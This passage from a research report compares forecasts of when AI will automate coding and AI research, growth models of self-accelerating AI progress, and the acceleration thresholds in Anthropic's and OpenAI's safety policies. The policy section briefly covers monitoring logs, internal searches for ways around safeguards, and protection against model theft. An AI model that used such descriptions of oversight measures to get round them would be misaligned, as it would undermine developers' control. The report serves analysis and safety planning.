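| Change | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| AC at 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

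The AC threshold matters least. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months, while lowering the present uplift to 1.2x adds almost a year. Doubling the gain (the uplift minus 1) needed for an AC adds five months, as does halving the gain that engineers have now. The threshold matters less because the gains at 20x and 32x are less than one doubling apart, whereas the evidence on present uplift runs from 1.04x to 4x, a range of more than six doublings in gain.

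The doubling time matters more when the present uplift is low, because more doublings remain. Lengthening it from 5 months to 7 delays the AC by about 8 months if uplift is now 2x, and 13 months if it is 1.2x.

### Evidence for the three numbers

Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently speeds up coding by 2x. His lower bound comes from a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. At the high end, a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4x, which is three times the gain in Kokotajlo's estimate. Ryan Greenblatt also gave him a private estimate of 1.7x, but this covered all the labour in AI research, so the figure for coding alone should be higher.

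The August update describes uplift as a speed-up. If an uplift of 2x instead meant the equivalent of twice as many engineers, the speed-up would be only about 1.4x by the model's square-root rule. The AC would then arrive about six months later, assuming it still corresponds to a 20x speed-up.

The doubling time comes from two Anthropic surveys, which gave an uplift of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4x for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold between them, so it doubled about every two months. Because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend in capabilities, the AI Futures Project instead used the later date at which the trend would have reached that level, and got 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

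Two surveys can't show whether growth is exponential, since an exponential curve fits any two increasing values. The surveys also differ in method. The first figure is a median for people selected from the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. Small errors in the first figure greatly change the estimated doubling time because the figure is close to 1. If the true value were 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the same calculation would give a doubling time of 4.8 months instead of 3.5.

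The full model's median for the AC threshold is 32x. The simple version uses 20x because the full model leaves out the possibility that AI will do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. An AI that only matches the human staff when working alone can still give an uplift this large when working with them, because it takes the tasks it does quickly and the engineers concentrate on the rest. Under Amdahl's law, AI gives an uplift of 20x if it does 95% of the coding in almost no time, and 32x if it does about 97%.

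This leaves open whether AI can do the last few per cent of tasks. One commenter on the August update objected that no speed-up to human coders, however large, shows that AI can work without them. If AI does 95% of the work instantly but fails completely at some essential part of the rest, engineers are 20 times as productive, but the company still needs them. In that case the AC could arrive well after uplift reaches 20x. The threshold has a small effect on the date only if the last tasks are much like the others.

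### METR's simpler model

Kwa thought that the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, was hard to understand and too sensitive to time horizon. His own model has eight, leaves out time horizon and doesn't treat coding and research taste as separate skills. It consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, C is compute and L is human labour. f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, so people work only on the remaining 1 − f. If AI can do three quarters of the tasks, the same staff can put four times as much labour into each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly software improvements become harder to find.

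In the second equation, C·S is effective compute and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1, and v sets how steeply f rises. As f grows, AI research speeds up, which raises S and so raises f further.

Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, equivalent to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x, and that software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year. Going from 50% automation to 73% would take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. He assumed that human labour would double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year, while compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. He described the values as educated guesses, based on other models and asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the whole project.

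The median simulation in METR's model reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032, about four years after the AC in Kokotajlo's example. But uplift grows in a similar way in the two models. In METR's model, uplift is 1/(1 − f), so uplift minus 1 equals f/(1 − f). With a logistic curve for f, this quantity grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. The three-number model assumes the same exponential growth.

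The same method gives a doubling time for Kwa's inputs. If software efficiency grows 5x a year and compute grows 2.6x, effective compute grows 13x a year. Uplift minus 1 then doubles about every 9 months in the middle of his range for v. The full range of v gives doubling times of about 5 to 14 months, which puts Kokotajlo's 5 months at the fast end.

Starting from 37.5% automation in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range, uplift would reach about 2.1x in August, almost exactly Kokotajlo's estimate, so the level of uplift is not the main disagreement. At a steady 9 months per doubling, AI would do 95% of the work in late 2029 and 99% in late 2031. The simulations give a slightly later date, presumably because slower growth in compute and diminishing returns outweigh the help from AI.

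Kwa's endpoint is also different. It covers all of AI research, including planning that an AC could leave to people, and an automation level of 99% means an uplift of 100x. But his uplift is equivalent to having more workers, so by the square-root rule 100x would be only about 10x in speed. If Kokotajlo's figures are for speed, as the August update describes them, the milestones are closer together than they look and the growth rates differ more.

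Kwa made several assumptions that he considered conservative. His curve approaches 100% automation but never reaches it. The coding curve in the AI Futures Model rises towards 105%, so it crosses 100% at a finite level of effective compute. Kwa called the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but without some ceiling above 100%, the AC would never arrive in the model. An ordinary logistic curve, with a ceiling of 100%, would be at about 95% where this one crosses 100%, so the choice of ceiling in effect determines how the model treats the last 5% of the work.

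Kwa's use of a Cobb-Douglas function to combine labour and compute favours earlier dates. Lifland had avoided this function because it implies that infinite compute would bring infinitely fast progress. Kwa didn't find that so implausible, since infinite compute might produce superintelligence within weeks. He also noted that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, too little for the choice of formula to matter much.

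His results depend most on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Both would have to be near the unfavourable end of their ranges to delay 99% automation beyond 2036. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That conclusion seems too strong, because his model's inputs come partly from other forecasts of the same kind. The model does show that a forecaster can leave out superhuman taste and accelerating time horizons and still expect very capable AI in the early 2030s.

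### Assumptions that could move the dates

Both models extrapolate far from a short record. Kwa wanted to test his model on earlier data, but AI did so little AI research before 2025 that there was almost nothing to predict. The AI Futures Project considers steady exponential growth a reasonable default but expects it to accelerate as the AC approaches and few coding tasks remain for people.

Halstead describes one way growth could slow instead. AI might keep getting better at technical work without becoming equally good at judging evidence or doing what its developers intend. Engineers would then have to keep checking code that AI wrote in seconds. This problem has already limited uplift, so the past trend partly accounts for it, but it could limit uplift more as other abilities improve. Partly for this reason, he lowered the model's probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%,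 and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

Bias in the staff surveys affects the two most important numbers, the present uplift and the doubling time, differently. If employees always report three times the true gain, the present uplift is too high but the doubling time is right, because the exaggeration cancels out. If they exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic, the doubling time is wrong too. For example, if the 1.25x was accurate but the true figure for Mythos Preview was 2x instead of 4x, the gain doubled only twice, and the AI Futures Project's trend correction gives a doubling time of about 6.3 months instead of 3.5. With Kokotajlo's other medians, the AC would then arrive in November 2028.

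More recent self-reports would give much earlier dates. The 12x estimate from Anthropic's staff was double the estimate from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Using 12x as the present coding uplift, with a five-month doubling time, would put the AC only four months away. But the estimate covers all their work, not only coding, and the staff may have overestimated the speed-up.

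The AI Futures Model also assumes that training data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks that modelling data separately would probably give a later date for the AC, at least if developers can't rely on AI-generated data. They could then have plenty of engineering labour but still lack good examples of the month-long projects they want AI to learn.

Retraining delays matter more after the AC. A better algorithm doesn't improve the AI researchers until the company has trained a model with it. Earlier versions of the AI Futures Model left out this delay. The August version simulates the leading developer's training run, which makes very fast progress from AC to superintelligence less likely. Halstead suspects there are other unavoidable delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he makes the step from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI take at least six months.

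Another correction in August removed the assumption that people were achieving the current rate of progress without AI's help. If AI already helps, effective compute is growing faster than it would without that help, and each gain in ability takes more effective compute than the model assumed. The model then added AI's help on top, which counted some of that help twice and made the AC arrive too early. This error would have grown as AI became more useful.

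The dates are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. The AI Futures Project's earlier documents implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although its forecasters had hardly considered them and some had assumed there would be none. Since August 2026, the forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues kept essentially the same condition in November, when they moved their forecast for a SAR forward to 2027.

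This makes the forecasts harder to check. If there is no AC in the summer of 2028, development may have paused, or uplift may have grown more slowly than Kokotajlo assumed. His example can be tested sooner, because it implies a coding uplift of 3x by January 2027 and 5x by June.

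## Growth models of AI research that feeds on itself

Economists have also studied how better AI speeds up AI research, using much smaller models than the AI Futures Model. They hold the number of chips and human researchers fixed and ask when AI progress would still keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires only that each improvement in AI make the next one come sooner, whereas meeting a forecast date requires a certain speedup, such as 3x over two years.

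### The condition for acceleration

These models build on a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is software efficiency and R is research effort, then

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because some of the extra effort goes into duplicate work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 30% if effort stays the same.

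Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1.

If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings at a constant pace take 30 months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.07, so the first ten doublings take about 22 months and the eleventh takes six weeks. With the same λ and β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 0.90, so the first ten take more than four years and the eleventh takes eight and a half months.

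In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink towards zero and add up to about 45 months, at which point the equation makes software infinitely efficient. But a real company needs time to train each new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, shows that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes quickly approaches zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without doing this, so r above 1 doesn't by itself imply an explosion within a few years.

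### Estimates of r from past research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) explain r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. If doubling the input doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

When research input grows at a steady rate, software efficiency settles at a growth rate where the benefit of extra research effort offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. At that point, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency and input both triple every year, r is 1. Researchers can therefore measure r without knowing λ and β separately.

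In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate with earlier ones. Two come from Forethought: *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and the later *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Thomas Houlden). Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made another in 2024, using the history of chess programs.

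| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | – | 1–4 |

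Most of these ranges include values both above and below 1, and the projected pace of research depends heavily on which side of 1 the true value falls. With λ at 0.6, the chess estimate implies that after ten doublings of software efficiency, research would slow to about 43% of its original pace, while the language model estimate implies that it would speed up to seven times that pace.

The value of r is uncertain partly because estimates of how fast software efficiency grows vary. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3x a year for the initial training of language models, and of 3.5x and 10x a year for all the methods that go into a model. If research input triples every year, efficiency growth of 3x a year gives an r of 1, while 10x gives an r of 2.1.

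An estimate that counts researchers as the only research input attributes to them gains that came partly from having more chips for experiments. It therefore overstates what adding researchers, human or AI, could achieve without more chips.

Training compute may also affect how much an algorithmic improvement helps. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress was about 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x at the frontier. Many past improvements may therefore have helped only because companies kept training larger models. In the extreme case Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms eventually bring no further gains until a company gets more chips. But researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might find different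 methods.

### How a shortage of chips limits the speed-up

The condition r > 1 assumes that research effort doubles whenever software efficiency does. It usually won't, because people still do some of the work and experiments need chips. Let e be the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by 1%. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λe − β), and progress accelerates only if

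r · e > 1

Suppose AI does all the labour, but labour and experiment compute contribute equally in a Cobb-Douglas function. A 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by only 0.5%, so r must exceed 2. Among the central estimates in the table, none is that high. (Better algorithms might also make some experiments cheaper, which would raise e.)

Economists more often use the elasticity of substitution, σ, than the AI Futures Model's ρ. The two are related by σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-minimising company will increase its ratio of chips to researchers by σ%. Chips and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back the other. The function is Cobb-Douglas if σ = 1.

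The next table shows how much research effort increases when a company gets more AI labour but no more chips, starting from equal weights. The AI Futures Project's median for ρ corresponds to a σ of about 0.87.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.67 | 2.3x | 3.3x | 4x |
| 0.87 | 2.9x | 6.8x | About 100x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No limit |
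| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | No limit |

The top row matches Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. The software progress multiplier is lower still. At σ = 0.67 and λ = 0.6, even unlimited AI labour would make software progress only about 2.3 times as fast.

A low σ also weakens the feedback as AI labour grows. At σ = 0.5, e falls from 0.5 to 0.09 when AI labour increases tenfold, so r would have to exceed 11 for progress to keep accelerating. With any σ below 1 and a fixed number of chips, the acceleration eventually ends, however high r is. At σ = 2, e rises towards 1 as AI labour comes to dominate, and the condition approaches r > 1.

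There is little evidence about σ in AI research. According to Tadepalli, models of AI-driven growth, including the "compute-centric" model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, assume an elasticity between tasks of 0.5 to 0.67. These values are based on studies of how machines and workers replace each other across the whole economy, which may be a poor guide to the trade-off between engineers and chips in an AI laboratory.

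Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI developers directly. They compiled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how the companies responded to changes in the relative price of compute and labour. The price of compute has fallen quickly while wages haven't, so companies should spend a growing share of their budgets on compute if compute and labour are substitutes, and a shrinking share if they are complements.

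In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, research labour and computing power are substitutes. Their second model accounts for the growing size of state-of-the-art models. If a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the latest model, cheaper chips don't necessarily make experiments cheaper. Under this model, the same spending data suggest that labour and computing power are complements. So the best available data can't settle whether unlimited AI labour would speed up research twofold or a hundredfold, and all of it comes from years when people did nearly all the work.

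Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give randomly chosen teams more labour or more compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little, compute is already a bottleneck.

Companies can also overcome a shortage by spending more. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to produce more capable AI. This economic feedback could sustain an acceleration even if software feedback alone couldn't, but it is likely to be slower because factories, power stations and data centres take time to build. It may already be important. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's recent progress to spending on compute that is growing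 even faster than its models' capabilities.

### When AI can do only some research tasks

Assuming that R grows in proportion to A treats having more AI researchers as equivalent to having better ones. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks.

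Progress in efficiency alone makes some tasks very cheap, but people still have to do the others. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and the tasks have an elasticity of substitution σ, then unlimited AI labour can multiply research effort by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0, this equals the uplift in METR's simpler model, so automating 90% of tasks gives at most 10x. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 6x when AI can do half the tasks and about 370x when it can do 90%. Each newly automated task raises the limit more than the one before.

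Progress in capability alone also fails, because AI can do more of the tasks but the same chips have to cover all of them, and there are no more AI researchers than before. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and Tadepalli finds that both must exceed 1. Unlike the simple model, his allows self-sustaining acceleration even if AI never automates all research, provided the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

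He estimates efficiency from the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Because the data cover a short period and only open models, he combines this estimate with three estimates of progress in training efficiency. A given amount of compute then does about 2.5 times as much work each year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates gives an r of 1.07.

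For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He credits 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He then uses the distribution of work across METR's 96 tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. With his values for substitution and staff growth, r for capability is 3.45. Even if σ were 0, so that tasks couldn't substitute for one another, r would be about 1.35.

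Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values of these inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%, and its growth rate had by far the largest effect on the outcome. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because he chose the distributions to cover the published evidence. It may also be too high. The model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and for training new models. The capability estimate assumes that METR's tasks resemble AI research, although they are much tidier. It also assumes that AI can do any task shorter than its time horizon, but a two-hour decision about which project to abandon may be harder for AI than a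 two-day programming task.

### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues avoid counting automated tasks by measuring AI progress on the ECI. They multiply three quantities: the return to research (r), the increase in research effort for each extra ECI point, and the number of ECI points that better software brings. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1.

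They take r to be 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have grown about threefold a year. They estimate the effect of better software from the relationship between compute and ECI scores, assuming that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in training compute. A tenfold improvement raises the score by about 15 points, and a doubling raises it by about 4.5. With r at 1, research effort must double over those 4.5 points, or rise about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

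When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The observed increase, from 1x to 4x over 16 points, is about 9% a point, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

This calculation probably overstates how much AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to the staff's own work. If labour and compute contribute equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which lowers the figure to a little over 4% a point.

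The 15% threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the observed 9%. But tenfold growth doesn't fit the rest of the calculation well. Combined with the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute, it should have raised the ECI by about 25 points a year. The actual rise has been about 15, close to the 17 expected from threefold growth. Adjusting the number of ECI points per doubling to match the actual rise gives a threshold of about 17% with threefold growth and 12% with tenfold growth. Both are above 9%, so the conclusion is more robust than it seems when each input is considered separately.

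Cunningham and colleagues raise a better objection in their own paper. The 9% is an average over a period that began when AI was of little use, but the condition depends on how much the next ECI point will add. They expect the figure to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite a test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

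A later survey probably doesn't support this. Anthropic's staff now report a gain of about 12x, which is what meeting the threshold over those 16 points would have required. But they reported it for an internal model that is probably well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. If that model scored 10 points higher than Opus 4.8, a 12x gain would be just under 10% per point.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of full coding automation in 2028 doesn't depend on meeting the threshold either. If the ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year and uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, coding uplift grows by about 5.5% per ECI point when it is 2x, and never by more than 11% per point. His forecast relies on continued growth in chips and staff, which the condition deliberately leaves out.

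In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. Research inputs may already be growing much faster than threefold, in which case values of r from earlier years may no longer apply. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

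### Naam's argument that the loop is far too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the feedback would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He links his chart of the feedback's strength to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, but that paper's central figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough.

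Less generous inputs can produce a gap as large as Naam's. If AI has doubled the productivity of research staff instead of quadrupling it, and labour accounts for half of research effort, then total effort has risen about 1.4-fold over 16 points, or roughly 2% per point. The feedback would then need to be about seven times stronger. These inputs are at least as plausible as the staff's estimates, so the disagreement is mostly about how much AI helps researchers today and how much a shortage of chips limits their work.

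Naam's main evidence that AI helps less than people think comes from OpenAI, whose models could complete research tasks without help 80% of the time only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. That task length was similar in July to the average for the first seven months of 2026. If better models aren't doing longer research tasks, the extra ECI points may be adding little research effort. But this measure counts a task as a failure whenever a person steps in, so it misses the time saved when, for example, an engineer spends ten minutes correcting four hours of AI work.

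Naam's second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running many AI agents in parallel finishes a set of problems sooner but adds little ability to solve harder ones. If so, λ may be much lower for AI than for the human researchers whose work provides the estimates of r. Cutting λ from 0.6 to 0.2 with β at 0.5 reduces r from 1.2 to 0.4. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that adding agents and compute brings more repetition and waste. These arguments seem strongest for conceptual breakthroughs, but much of AI research consists of trying many separate modifications, where working in parallel should help more.

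Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises further arguments on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model in which ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find, and concluded that this makes an intelligence explosion less likely. But every model here already assumes that ideas become harder to find, and an explosion depends on whether that difficulty grows faster than AI adds research effort.

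The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. Researchers can check many results in AI research, so AI can practise it thousands of times. He also calculates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it works about ten times faster and never stops. Even if he is right, research might not keep accelerating after the initial speed-up from AI taking over.

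### A large speed-up without a self-sustaining loop

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the initial jump in research effort and the value of r as separate parameters. The initial jump determines how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over research, and r determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

If Patel's figure of 50x is right and chips impose no limit, software progress becomes about 10 times as fast with λ = 0.6. If β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and progress slows from then on. If software efficiency had been tripling every year, ten doublings would now take just over a year, compared with more than six years at the old pace. Progress returns to its old pace only after software efficiency has doubled more than 22 times.

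A shortage of chips would make the burst much smaller and shorter. With σ at 0.67 and the same increase in labour, software progress becomes only about twice as fast. It returns to its old pace before software efficiency has doubled twice, unless the company gets more chips or staff.

A burst can also end because AI improves only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of burst a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute. If AI makes one of them need only a tenth as much, overall efficiency improves 1.8-fold, and it can't more than double unless the other process improves too. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, better code can at most double its speed.

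They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models. AI could therefore become very good at optimising its own software while improving much more slowly at work that depends on scarce data.

The initial jump can affect a forecast date much more than whether r is above 1 does. In the example without a chip shortage, raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time for ten doublings from just over a year to about five months. Without the initial jump, ten doublings take about four and a half years, even with r at 1.2.

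## Acceleration thresholds in developers' safety policies

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies both call for stronger precautions if AI research speeds up enough. Anthropic set its threshold at two times an earlier pace of progress, and OpenAI set its at five times. They chose multiples because a company needs a test it can apply to itself, and nobody can directly observe whether progress will keep accelerating, which is what economists' models address. Both companies also count the threshold as crossed if AI becomes good enough at research, whatever the speed-up.

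### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One threshold covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, which probably suits its models best and is easier to assess. Faster AI progress could also bring all the other dangers sooner.

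Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This resembles the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), except that the AI has to match one company's staff rather than the best researchers in the world.

The second way is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve at double each of two baseline rates: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI gave such help. It must also be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that the present trend would probably lead to even faster progress. The three-generation minimum applies only to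 the second baseline, and Anthropic doesn't specify how long the doubling must last.

In a footnote, Anthropic explains that doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, effective compute grows 9-fold, and a year at double the rate brings 81-fold growth. If compute still triples, algorithmic efficiency must grow 27-fold, which takes a software progress multiplier of 3x.

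Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research several times. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic 2026). The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The higher level was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute, which Anthropic had defined in October 2024 as roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year, equal to two years of growth at the average 2018–2024 rate. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower level, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it wanted.

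Two weeks later, version 3.0 reworded the test for dramatic acceleration, which AI would now meet if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The phrase could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress in capabilities, which is much harder to double. If labour and compute contribute equally and the company gets no extra chips, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up algorithmic progress about 1.4x and overall progress about 1.2x. To reach 2x overall, researchers would need to become 9 times as productive.

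The current version doesn't specify any years, which raises the threshold again. If the pace of progress had already doubled in early 2024, as benchmark scores suggest, a further doubling would be about 4x the 2018–2024 pace. That is faster than the 3x that METR's forecasters thought unlikely before 2029, although the 3x had to last two years.

In July Anthropic also considered a case in which AI's help only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI doubles it back to where it was, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling out. It wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI makes AI better at an increasing rate, but admits that this has been hard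 to put into measurable terms.

### What crossing it commits Anthropic to

Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. For AI this capable, the company plans to do ambitious research into protecting its models from theft, and to log all critical development work so that AI can search the logs for signs of trouble. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically, and to run an internal search for ways around its safeguards that finds more of them than paid outsiders do. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes the security and monitoring measures as steps that Anthropic plans to have taken by the time it reaches the threshold.

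Anthropic has completed parts of this plan. It had launched the security research projects by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, about three months early, the company used an automated system to meet its goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards. The comparison covered only safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic treats the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

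The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. A developer past the threshold should be able to make a strong argument that even a leading state couldn't steal its models, and that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't, because a company that paused might let less careful competitors take the lead.

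The firmer duties apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. If it publishes a risk report on such a model with important information missing, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment in public. Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and wait until it can or until it loses its lead.
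- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions.

If a less careful competitor is close behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it might pause anyway.

### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of deployment. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

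A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement in two ways, according to the definition quoted in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on an online forum. The first, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The second, the lagging indicator, is to bring about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, and it suggests that such a step might then take only four weeks.

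Producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time means moving at five times the pace, and OpenAI's example of four weeks implies that an ordinary generation took about 20. But the essay objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement, explained how to compare one release with another, or specified how many months count as "several". This makes the 5x threshold hard to apply. For example, if OpenAI split each large release into two smaller ones, the time between releases would halve even if research hadn't sped up.

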